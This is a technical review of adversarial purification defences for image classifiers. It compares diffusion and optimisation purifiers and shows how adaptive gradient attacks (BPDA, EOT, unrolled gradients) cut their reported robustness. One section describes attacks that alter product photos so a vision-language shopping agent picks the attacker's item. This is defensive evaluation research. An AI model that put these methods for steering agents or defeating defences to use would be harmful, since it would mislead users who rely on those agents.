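An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full amount. The $\ell_2$ length of that change is

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 1.74.$$

A purifier that searches an $\ell_2$ ball, as PurSAMERE does, needs a radius of at least 1.74 to guarantee that it can reach $x$. That radius also allows changes the attacker could not have made, such as turning one black pixel white. This changes three values by 1 each, so its $\ell_2$ length is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

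The opposite mismatch, an $\ell_\infty$ purifier against an $\ell_2$ attack, is worse. An attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 can use all of it on a single value, changing that value by up to 127 levels. To be sure of undoing the attack, the purifier needs an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 127 levels, which also lets it move every other value that far.

SOAP uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget and stays far below this. Its five steps of 4 levels can move a value by at most 20 levels, whatever the nominal budget. Even so, the label-consistency version classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. Shi and colleagues conclude that their budget limits only the purifier and requires no assumptions about the attack. This is reasonable for oblivious attacks that stop just past the decision boundary.

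In *TARO*, the defender has to choose how far the target lies beyond the fine denoised image. *TARO* lists the need to tune this distance for each kind of attack as a limitation. The basic version does best against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, it benefits from the penalty on disagreement between noise levels or from a learned model of perturbations.

### Estimating the budget from the surrogate loss

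Mao and colleagues' rule requires the defender to know the attack budget. Shi and colleagues try to infer it. They purified PGD-attacked images with a range of budgets and plotted the average surrogate loss against the purification budget. The loss fell as this budget grew, then levelled off. The bend in the curve, which they call the elbow, was close to the true attack budget in every case, usually slightly above it.

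This is probably because PGD pushes many pixel values to the edge of its ball. A purifier with a smaller budget cannot fully restore those values, while one with the full budget can reach $x$ and its low surrogate loss. Increasing the budget further then reduces the loss only a little. But the curves are averages over many images changed by the same attack with the same budget. The curve for a single image is much noisier, and a service that receives clean images along with several kinds of attack will not find a common elbow.

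SOAP therefore chooses, for each image, the smallest budget that gives the lowest surrogate loss. Shi and colleagues found that slightly overestimating the budget improved accuracy, as Song and colleagues had with PixelDefend. They argue that an underestimate leaves part of the perturbation in place, whereas training on noisy images prepares the network for the extra changes an overestimate introduces.

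The table compares accuracy under this choice with accuracy under the best budget for each image, which Shi and colleagues picked using the true label.

| Dataset, network and surrogate loss | Clean, no purification | Clean, purified | PGD, purified | PGD, best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, reconstruction | 97.57% | 97.56% | 61.88% | 64.76% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, rotation | 73.64% | 71.97% | 38.53% | 39.40% |
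| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, label consistency | 86.36% | 84.07% | 51.42% | 62.29% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28, rotation | 88.68% | 90.94% | 51.90% | 52.61% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, label consistency | 57.86% | 52.91% | 27.55% | 31.82% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28, label consistency | 74.04% | 61.01% | 37.53% | 47.07% |

With rotation prediction, the best budget adds less than one point of accuracy under PGD. Nearly all the remaining errors are on images that no budget in the range would have corrected, so the purifier was moving them in the wrong direction, not by the wrong distance. With label consistency on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the purifier gets 48.6% of the attacked images wrong. The best budget would add 10.9 points, correcting fewer than a quarter of those errors.

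For a clean image the right budget is zero, but SOAP tends to change the image because its surrogate loss can usually still go down a little. The resulting loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing on MNIST to 13 points on CIFAR-100, though in one case purification improved accuracy. These figures don't include the accuracy lost by training the network for two tasks. An ordinary ResNet-18 reached 90.54% on CIFAR-10, so training with rotation prediction had already lowered accuracy by about 17 points before any purification.

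### Diffusion noise as a budget

Diffusion purifiers like DiffPure usually don't restrict the output to a norm ball around the input. The amount of noise determines how far the output can drift, because more noise leaves less of the received image to guide the reconstruction. With the standard noise schedule, 100 of the 1,000 forward steps add noise with a standard deviation of about 43 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, relative to the image, and 150 steps add about 66, while the attack changes each value by at most 8.

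In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this noise. They ran DiffPure with five denoising steps on 512 CIFAR-10 images and attacked the whole system with 200 steps of PGD at 8/255, averaging over the purifier's randomness.

| Forward steps | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.38% | 42.16% |
| 110 | 91.21% | 43.75% |
| 120 | 91.01% | 44.53% |
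| 130 | 89.84% | 47.85% |
| 140 | 89.45% | 48.43% |
| 150 | 87.89% | 49.02% |

With 512 images, differences of a point between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the trend is the same in both columns throughout. Going from 100 to 150 steps costs 4.5 points on clean images and gains 6.9 under attack. If attackers have altered a share $q$ of the inputs, the change raises overall accuracy only when

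$$6.9\,q > 4.5\,(1 - q),$$

which means that $q$ has to exceed about 40%. A defender who expects few attacks may still prefer more noise if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues blame the trade-off on the diffusion model's training. The model has learned the way back from noised clean images, but DiffPure gives it noised adversarial images. Adding noise makes the two more alike, at the price of destroying the picture's overall structure. Their own method, also called ADBM, fine-tunes the model on images of the form

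$$\sqrt{\alpha(t)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is an adversarial perturbation. The factor $c(t)$ shrinks to zero as the denoising proceeds, so the model learns a path that starts at a noised adversarial image and ends at the clean one. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 4.4 points higher than DiffPure's on average, with similar clean accuracy. The better trade-off comes from knowing what perturbations look like, so it may shrink when an attack produces a different kind.

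### A separate noise level for each image

The same noise level may be too low for some images and too high for others. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of both, using DiffPure with 100 forward steps. One attacked image keeps enough of its perturbation to be misclassified. Another is classified as a "frog" after 100 steps but correctly as a "dog" after 60, although the two purified images look almost the same.

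Sun and colleagues' method, SSNI, uses the length of each image's score to estimate how much noise the image needs. The score tends to be longer where images are improbable. On a batch of CIFAR-10 images, the average score length rose steadily as the PGD budget went from 0 to 8/255. SSNI therefore adds less noise to images with short scores, and the team reports higher clean and robust accuracy than with a fixed noise level.

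The frog and dog examples show only that a better level exists for some images, much as SOAP's best budgets do. Finding that level without the label is harder. Sun and colleagues also argue, correctly, that variable levels can produce every output a fixed level can and more, but some of the additional outputs have the wrong label. The method works only if the score's length indicates the strength of the attack, and an attacker may find a perturbation that leaves the length unchanged.

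### Perturbations that are not additive

A norm ball fits some attacks badly at any radius. Suppose an attacker covers part of a 32 × 32 image with a 7 × 7 patch. The patch replaces 147 colour values, and each may change by as much as 1. An $\ell_\infty$ ball needs radius 1 to allow such changes, and a ball that large contains every possible image. The $\ell_2$ length of the change can reach $\sqrt{147} \approx 12.1$, about seven times the 1.74 that an ordinary attack can produce. *NAPPure* notes that one can describe blur, patches and distortion as additive perturbations, but the ball then has to be so large that it contains plausible images from several classes.

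NAPPure instead describes the attack by its own parameters $\theta$, such as the blur kernel, the position and content of the patch, or the field of shifts that distorts the picture. With $f(x, \theta)$ for the image after such a perturbation, it looks for an image and a perturbation together:

$$\min_{x,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|D(x + \sigma\epsilon) - x\|_2^2 + \lambda_1 \phi(\theta) + \lambda_2 \|x_{\text{adv}} - f(x, \theta)\|_2^2.$$

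The first term is the denoising error that Score-Opt also uses. The function $\phi$ grows with the strength of the perturbation, and the last term requires the image and the perturbation to together reproduce the received image. The search starts from the received image with no perturbation, then updates the image and the perturbation in turn.

The penalty $\phi$ serves as a purification budget. It discourages a strong blur or a large patch, but it does not limit how many intensity levels a pixel may move. If the perturbation is additive and every perturbation is equally likely, the last two terms of the objective no longer affect the choice of $x$, because adding the difference $x_{\text{adv}} - x$ to any $x$ reproduces the received image exactly. The method then maximises the probability of $x$, with no limit on how far $x$ may be from $x_{\text{adv}}$.

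On distorted traffic signs, robust accuracy was 57% with $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 1 reduced it to 6%, because the penalty kept the method from undoing the distortion. Also raising $\lambda_2$ to 100 brought it back up to 53%, so the ratio of the weights seems to matter more than either weight alone.

These are the robust accuracies on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. One version of NAPPure is given the type of attack, and the other combines models of all four attack types.

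| Attack | DiffPure | NAPPure, type known | NAPPure, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.52% | 86.91% | 76.17% |
| Patch | 46.29% | 74.22% | 57.23% |
| Distortion | 21.88% | 51.37% | 37.37% |
| Additive, 24/255 | 60.74% | 83.20% | 66.40% |

Modelling the perturbation clearly helps, although much of the gain depends on knowing its type. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where the version for distortions also lowered clean accuracy from 96.68% to 84.38%. The absolute figures are probably too high. DiffPure's robust accuracy against additive attacks on CIFAR-10 was 79.10% in these tests, compared with 42% to 49% in the table from *ADBM*. The two papers used different diffusion models, but such a large gap suggests the attacks on NAPPure and its competitors were weaker than those in *ADBM*.

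The number of steps also limits how far the purified input can move. Under the patch attack on traffic signs, robust accuracy was 63.48% after 100 steps, 72.26% after 200 and 74.22% after 500, then fell to 60.74% after 1,000. *NAPPure* attributes the decline to over-optimised perturbation parameters. Perhaps the method eventually treats real parts of the sign as part of the patch. The defender therefore has to choose when to stop, because lowering the objective further can reduce robust accuracy.

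The size of the blur kernel plays a role similar to $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$. When the defence used a 5 × 5 kernel, robust accuracy was 86.91% against 5 × 5 blurs and 91.80% against 3 × 3 blurs. The defence works as long as its kernel is at least as large as the attacker's.

### Purifiers in front of vision-language agents

The experiments above use small pictures with one subject each. An AI agent that shops online receives a whole page, and a few letters or one product photo may determine what it does. In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. In one task, the agent had to pick a requested product from five on a 960 × 540 page. In the other, TextVQA, it answered questions about text in photographs.

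Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, so existing purifiers shrink or stretch the input to fit. The study tested a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC) on inputs resized to 256 × 256 pixels and on overlapping tiles at the original resolution. On clean TextVQA images, the resized version lowered accuracy by 35.7 points and the tiled version by 4.0. On shopping pages, the drops were 16.5 and 3.0 points. Resizing destroys small text, and no choice of noise level can restore it.

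Part of the difference on TextVQA comes from how the agent combined several random purifications of the same image. The tiled version lost 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 purifications and 10.8 when it averaged the scores of four. Both losses are far below 35.7 points. The tiled version did more harm with a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it lost about 26.5 points on TextVQA, compared with 58.8 for resizing.

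In the attacks on shopping pages, the attacker altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255. These changes are visible, but two people labelled the altered photos at least as accurately as clean ones, so the correct choice was still clear. Without a defence, the agent picked the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. The table gives the accuracy lost on clean pages, the accuracy against attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defence, and the accuracy against attackers who knew both. The noise levels are fractions of the diffusion model's full range.

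| Defence | Clean points lost | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Fixed noise level 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% | not tested |
| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Fixed noise level 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% | not tested |
| Fixed noise level 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% | not tested |
| DC | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, more noise outside the mask | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
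| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% (20 pages) |

At the fixed levels, clean accuracy keeps falling as the noise grows, but accuracy under attack stops rising around 0.3. With only 60 attacked pages, the exact peak is uncertain.

DC adds noise up to level 0.4 inside a mask and up to 0.2 elsewhere. The mask covers the parts of the page that most activate the agent's vision network. Removing it changed accuracy under attack by 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 9.2. On 273 further pages the difference was 1.6 points, again consistent with zero. Extending the mask to the whole page lowered accuracy on clean pages by another 8.5 points and brought no benefit.

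Using a mask to purify only the product photos lowered clean accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page. The agent bases its choice on those photos, so they are both what the attacker alters and where purification reduces accuracy.

SSNI's estimates did no better. A fixed level of 0.175 matched SSNI's clean accuracy exactly and was 18.3 points more accurate under attack (17.9 points on the further pages). SSNI's estimated level rose by only 0.0008 on the attacked photos, from a clean average of 0.078. The score network evidently responds to a smooth, low-frequency perturbation much as it does to ordinary picture content.

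The estimates had some value, since SSNI was 23.3 points more accurate than a fixed noise level equal to its own average of 0.048. But SSNI added too little noise where the attack was. The attacks were also eight times the size that Sun and colleagues had in mind. At 8/255 on TextVQA, SSNI kept 84.7% accuracy and DC 87.6%, compared with 22.8% for no defence. So the case against estimated levels is strong for large, visible perturbations and much weaker for small ones.

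The attackers who knew the defence ran 60 steps of PGD through it on each page. JPEG compression lost most of its apparent protection, and DC and the fixed level of 0.2 each lost at least 30 points. SSNI fell from 45.0% to 30.0% on the 20 pages where the study tried this attack. DC with more noise outside the mask lost only 8.4 points. The extra noise lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points but raised accuracy against these attackers by 23 points.

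That trade-off may not hold against a stronger attack. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* treats the figures for diffusion purifiers as upper bounds, and its own checks support this caution. On 20 pages, tripling the number of attack steps and adding a restart lowered accuracy with the fixed level from 95% to 80%, but accuracy with DC fell only from 97.5% to 95%. On ten pages, raising the attack budget from 8/255 to 24/255 hardly changed accuracy with either purifier, and at 128/255, half the range of a pixel, the agent was still right about a third of the time.

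## How purifiers perform against attackers who know the defence

A direct PGD attack on a purified system needs the gradient of the loss after purification with respect to the pixels before it. For an ordinary network, one backward pass gives this gradient. With a purifier in front, the attacker may get a useless or misleading gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness as the obstacles to attacking diffusion purifiers. Purifiers that run an optimiser, such as SOAP, share most of these obstacles.

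### Differentiating through a purifier

Suppose the purifier starts at $z_0 = x_{\text{adv}}$ and takes gradient steps of size $\eta$ on a surrogate loss $L_s$:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L_s(z_t).$$

By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient picks up a factor of

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta \nabla^2 L_s(z_t)$$

at every step. Take a single pixel, and let $\eta$ times the curvature be 0.1 throughout. Each factor is then 0.9, and 40 steps shrink the gradient to 1.5% of its size. If the curvature has the opposite sign, each factor is 1.1 and the gradient grows 45-fold. In a real image, thousands of values have different factors and influence one another, so a few directions can swamp the rest. Some purifiers also clip values, take signed steps or keep the best of several results, and these operations have derivatives that are zero or undefined.

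Memory can also limit these attacks, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every purification step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tried this on a purifier that takes 1,500 steps, and their graphics card ran out of memory beyond 150. They instead used gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image after each step and recomputes the other results one step at a time during the backward pass. Memory use then stays constant, and the computation takes about twice as long.

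An attacker can also lose part of the gradient by accident. By default, PyTorch treats the purifier's inner gradient $\nabla L_s(z_t)$ as a constant when the attacker differentiates through the loop, so the curvature term disappears and every factor becomes $I$. *TARO* found this error in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier for CLIP. Restoring the missing term reduced the robust accuracies of CLIPure's two versions on CIFAR-10 from the reported 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0%.

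### BPDA and EOT

Attackers have two standard tools for such systems. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in its general form, replaces the derivative of the purifier $\pi$ with that of a simpler function $g$ that behaves roughly like it:

$$\nabla_x L(f(\pi(x)), y) \approx J_g(x)^\top\, \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z = \pi(x)}.$$

Here $J_g$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$. The usual choice is $g(x) = x$, which makes $J_g$ the identity. This is reasonable when the purifier changes its input only a little, but it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose a purifier replaces both pixels of a two-pixel image with their average, and the classifier's loss has gradient $(3, -1)$ at the purifier's output. Identity BPDA raises the first pixel and lowers the second by the same amount, so neither the average nor the loss changes. The true gradient at the input is $(1, 1)$, so raising both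 pixels by $\alpha$ would have raised the loss by $2\alpha$.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. The attacker runs the purifier $N$ times on the same input with different random draws $\omega_n$ and averages the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[L(f(\pi_\omega(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(\pi_{\omega_n}(x)), y).$$

Averaging the gradient over $N$ random draws reduces its random error by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so 20 draws reduce the error by a factor of about 4.5 but require 20 times the computation. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step has to differentiate through 4,000 purifications for each image. Researchers are tempted to cut this computation, and every cut favours the defence, because robust accuracy counts an image as safe whenever the attack fails, whatever the reason.

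### Nine test-time defences, measured again

Croce and colleagues re-examined nine defences that optimise or adapt something at test time. Seven purify the input, and the other two change the network's computation. Of those two, SODEF adds a layer that solves a differential equation, and closed-loop control corrects internal activations. Two of the purifiers are not yet described in this report. ATLD+ changes the image in a single step so that a discriminator rates it as cleaner. Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP) adds noise, follows a learned score for ten steps, and averages the classifier's probabilities over ten such runs.

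The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, except for closed-loop control, which used 2/255. The first row shows the defence that did worst relative to its static model. The last column compares each defence's inference time with the static model's.

| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-Purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
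| Hedge defence | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Contrastive reverse attack (Mao and colleagues) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary layer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| SOAP, label consistency | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

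All nine reported figures were too high. (For closed-loop control, 34.5% is what Croce and colleagues got when they repeated the original oblivious attack. Its designers had reported 50%.)

The first four defences scored below their own static models, but only AID-Purifier clearly reduced robustness. It scored 5.5 points below its static model on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 points below on CIFAR-100. The other three defences' deficits are small for tests on 1,000 images, where the contrastive reverse attack's one-point loss amounts to ten images. Hedge defence fell two points below one network and roughly matched two others. The evidence that these three defences add no robustness is much stronger than the evidence that they reduce it.

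The contrastive method's original gain may have come from its comparison images, which the released code takes from the same attacked batch. When Croce and colleagues gave it separate comparison images that the attacker could not see, the method did not beat the static model even against an oblivious attack.

The anti-adversary layer added nothing. SOAP, ATLD+ and closed-loop control added a few points, but to networks with almost no robustness. ADP is the one clear success in the table. It took an ordinary network from 0% to 33.7%, though several of the static models above it do far better in a small fraction of the time. On SVHN, with an attack budget of 12/255, AID-Purifier likewise raised a weak network from 10.5% to 29.1%, which a longer attack cut to 25.0%. Standard adversarial training gives more than 40% there, according to Croce and colleagues. None of the five defences built on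 an adversarially trained network made that network more robust.

Different attacks produced these results. Against SOAP, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images and the final purified image, whereas plain BPDA would have used only the final one. This pushes the whole purification path towards misclassification. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps. Against ADP they dropped BPDA, because each step of ADP is an ordinary network evaluation that an attacker can differentiate, although ADP's designers had thought the approximation necessary. Ten attack steps with 200 random draws each were enough.

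### Diffusion purifiers under better gradients

Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure using the adjoint method, which computes gradients by solving a second differential equation backwards. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients through a shortened version of the purifier, which removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. Under their attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%.

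The choice of attack affected measured robustness nearly as much as the choice of gradient. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, the usual benchmark for static models, but 46.84% under PGD with EOT. Many purification papers had relied on the standard version of AutoAttack, which its developers do not recommend for randomised defences.

Li and colleagues, who developed ADBM, then attacked DiffPure using exact gradients computed with checkpointing, 200 steps and 20 draws per step. DiffPure's accuracy under this attack was 45.83%. Doubling the number of draws gave 45.64% and doubling the number of steps gave 46.16%, so more draws or steps would probably not have made the attack much stronger. Du and colleagues used a similar attack on 510 images and purified each final image 50 times to get a stable prediction. They measured an accuracy of 42.75% for DiffPure.

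The next table compares BPDA with attacks that differentiate through the purifier, again at 8/255. The figures for GDMP and DISCO come from Lee and Kim, and the others come from Du and colleagues. GDMP is a diffusion purifier that keeps steering its output towards the received image, while DISCO uses no diffusion model.

| Purifier | BPDA | Gradient through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.08% | 42.75% |
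| Discrete-time diffusion purifier (DDPM) | 76.47% | 35.29% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Energy-based purifier, 1,500 steps | 49.80% | 6.08% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA ranks the five purifiers in the same order as the better gradients do, but it overstates the robust accuracy of each by 41 to 52 points. It can also hide large differences, since GDMP and the discrete-time purifier are less than a point apart under BPDA but 11 points apart under better gradients. Robust accuracy measured only with identity BPDA is therefore a poor guide to how much protection a purifier with many steps gives.

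Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found faults in every earlier implementation of checkpointing they inspected. In some, rounding made the backward pass evaluate the diffusion model at slightly different times from the forward pass. For guided purifiers, the code ignored the path by which the received image influences the guidance. This matters most for MimicDiffusion, which generates its output from pure noise and uses the received image only as guidance. Without that path, the attacker has no useful gradient. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but with the gradient repaired, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the system took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

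They also offer a theorem that a gradient attack on the full system changes the diffusion model's parameters. This is partly a matter of notation, since the network's weights never change and the attacker controls only the images they act on. But the theorem is right in practice that the attacker can steer the purifier into producing an image of the wrong class, and so doesn't need a perturbation that survives purification.

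### Counting failures when the purifier is random

With a random purifier, a classifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, and papers differ on what to count as a success. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing one purification per image understates the risk from an attacker who can resubmit the image. If each run is independently correct 90% of the time, ten runs are all correct only 35% of the time, while a majority vote over ten is correct more than 99% of the time.

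Kassis and colleagues measured robust accuracy in two ways. When an attack counted as successful if any of ten purifications failed, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 17.19% and GDMP's was 7.03%. With a majority vote over ten purifications, the figures were 39.45% and 16.8%.

The test behind the low figures is harsher than it first appears. The attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first error. An image that fails only once in a thousand runs would therefore have a 63% chance of being counted as broken even if the attack made no progress. This is a fair measure for a spam filter that lets people try repeatedly, but not for a system that sees each image once.

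Du and colleagues object to counting an attack as successful at the first failure, because a single purification can fail by chance. They saved the final images from DiffAttack's attack on DiffPure and purified each one 50 times. Accuracy was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the original paper, so some of the recorded successes had been unlucky draws. Poor evaluation can therefore make a purifier look worse than it is, as well as better. When they repeated their own attack three times on 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with a single purification and from 55% to 58% with 50.

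When the same counting rule is used, the results for DiffPure agree fairly well. Four groups using different code and classifiers measured its robust accuracy at between about 39% and 48% with a perturbation limit of 8/255. An ordinary network without DiffPure scores 0%, so the purifier provides robustness. But the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% at the same limit, and it needs one forward pass per image.

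Voting also fails against a perturbation that noise does not hide. Kassis and colleagues built a low-frequency attack that passes the image through a chain of filters, with separately optimised weights for every pixel, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was about 3% on CIFAR-10 with a vote over 128 purifications, and 0% on ImageNet. The attack limits perceptual difference instead of the perturbation's norm, so these figures belong to a different threat model from results at 8/255. They are still evidence against the idea that diffusion purifiers handle unfamiliar attacks by default. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not fix this, as accuracy was 0.78%.

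### Random or deterministic purifiers

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested how much of a diffusion purifier's robustness comes from removing perturbations, and how much from the attacker not knowing the random draws, by telling the attacker the draws. It compared a version of DiffPure that adds noise in both the forward and reverse processes with one that adds noise only in the forward process. Under PGD with ten draws per step, and without knowledge of the actual draws, the first version kept 47.27% accuracy and the second 42.19%. Knowing the forward noise was enough to break the second version almost completely, while the first kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the reverse noise. Hoang and colleagues quote the accuracies with all the noise known as 16.8% and 4.98%, respectively.

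So the denoising itself removes rather little of a well-aimed perturbation. Most of the protection comes from the randomness.

Hoang and colleagues conclude that purifiers should be deterministic. They argue that a random purifier's accuracy depends on keeping its random numbers secret, while a deterministic purifier's does not. A deterministic purifier also gives the same answer every time and can be evaluated without EOT. The counterargument is that an attacker cannot learn the random numbers in advance if the system draws fresh noise after the image arrives. Croce and colleagues accordingly assume that the attacker does not know the generator's state. On this view, the 4.98% figure is relevant only to systems whose random numbers are predictable.

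The second position seems stronger as a matter of security, but only if the noise still hinders an attacker who averages over it, and averaging removes some of the apparent benefit. For DiffPure, using ten draws per step instead of one lowered robust accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96% in a 20-step attack. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging can itself mislead the attacker because gradients from different purification paths conflict, so their attack concentrates on the vulnerable paths. When Kassis and colleagues repeated this attack with corrected gradients, it did no better than plain averaging on DiffPure (38.28% against 39.45%, a difference of three images) and worse on GDMP.

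The results of PurSAMERE, Hoang and colleagues' own purifier, depend strongly on the radius of the ball it searches.

| Search radius ($\ell_2$) | Clean | Oblivious PGD | BPDA, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18% | 87.88% | 48.17% |
| 2.5 | 88.45% | 86.73% | 63.35% |
| 3 | 85.68% | 84.17% | 69.08% |

PurSAMERE kept 67.9% accuracy on 1,000 images with the largest radius and 200 attack steps, and 63.9% against $\ell_2$ attacks with a budget of 1. Its classifier was trained on both ordinary and purified images, which probably helps.

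These results are weak evidence of robustness because the attacker used identity BPDA on a purifier that takes 232 optimisation steps. Hoang and colleagues compare their 67.9% with 42.2% for DiffPure and 47.7% for ADBM, but Li and colleagues obtained both of those numbers by differentiating through the whole purifier. Under BPDA, DiffPure scores above 80%, so a like-for-like comparison would put PurSAMERE behind. PurSAMERE is deterministic, which makes it easier to attack properly, but this evaluation did not do so. SOAP was also deterministic, and it fell to 3.7%.

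### Score-Opt, AAOpt and TARO

The best results for purifiers now come from methods that optimise the image under a diffusion prior. *TARO* compares several of them on CIFAR-10, each placed in front of a classifier that was not adversarially trained. TARO-2 combines two noise levels and needs no examples of attacks, while TARO-2-AA adds the perturbation model that AAOpt learns from attacks. Score-Opt-O is one of the two forms of Score-Opt. Attack perturbations were limited to 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm.

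| Purifier | BPDA, $\ell_\infty$ | One-step gradient, $\ell_\infty$ | One-step gradient, $\ell_2$ | Unrolled AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.40% | 51.25% | 82.11% | not given | 0.0% |
| Score-Opt-O | 81.36% | 64.96% | 79.09% | 74.22% | not given |
| AAOpt | 91.36% | 85.12% | 86.40% | 85.54% | 85.41% |
| TARO-2 | 88.90% | 88.27% | 69.21% | 71.09% | not given |
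| TARO-2-AA | 92.49% | 86.91% | 88.19% | 87.50% | 90.10% |

The attacks in the one-step columns use 20 steps of PGD with EOT, but approximate the gradient through the purifier's optimisation with a single step. The unrolled attack differentiates through the whole optimisation and averages over the random draws. Because this takes a lot of computation, it covers only 128 images. The low-frequency test uses 64 images and is repeated three times.

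TARO-2 loses 17 points when the attacker gets the unrolled gradient, so its 88.27% depended a good deal on the attacker using an approximate gradient. The 88% figure therefore overstates the zero-shot method's robustness to attackers who know the defence. TARO-2 was already weak against $\ell_2$ attacks, although the penalty on disagreement between noise levels raised its score there from 69.21% to 88.99%.

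The accuracy of AAOpt and TARO-2-AA hardly changes between the two $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which is the most encouraging result for purification in this literature. TARO-2-AA's 87.50% was measured on 128 images, so its sampling interval is about 81% to 92%, still well above Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71%. TARO-2's interval, roughly 63% to 78%, includes 73.71%.

These results call for caution. Score-Opt-O does more than nine points better under the attack that is supposed to be stricter. The small sample may explain part of the gap, but Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against random purifiers. The results in the unrolled column therefore come from a better gradient but possibly a weaker attack. These methods most need to be tested against PGD with EOT and the exact gradient over hundreds of steps, the combination that lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy.

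A second worry is that the attacker's gradient may be incomplete. At each step, TARO forms a target image by denoising and then treats it as a constant. If the attacker's gradient does the same, it omits how the target depends on the received image, and the attack reduces to something close to identity BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas tested a version of the purifier that doesn't treat the target as a constant. TARO-2's accuracy fell only from 88.27% to 86.51%, and TARO-2-AA's from 86.91% to 85.86%. These small drops are somewhat reassuring, but the change also alters the defence, and the test used the one-step gradient. A cleaner check would leave the purifier as it is and let only the attacker differentiate the target.

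The settings also varied with the attack. TARO-2 started from a higher noise level against BPDA than against PGD, and TARO-2-AA used different step sizes for different attacks, though a real defender would have to choose one configuration in advance. The learned perturbation model did not help on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures. Under PGD with EOT, the methods that use it, AAOpt and TARO-2-AA, kept 66.4% and 67.3% accuracy, while Score-Opt-O and TARO-2, which do not, kept 69.5% and 72.3%.

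If TARO-2-AA's figure survives stronger attacks, purification will have overtaken adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by more than ten points, without retraining the classifier. It would also be within a few points of the roughly 90% accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for people on images attacked with the same budget. That would be a remarkable jump from DiffPure's 40-odd per cent, but given the record of earlier defences, a large part of it is more likely to come from a weakness in the attack. Purification also adds computation to every prediction. Five purification steps on 128 images took TARO-2-AA 1.45 seconds on an A100 graphics card. The main tests used 20 steps and 20 random repeats, which comes to nearly a second per image.
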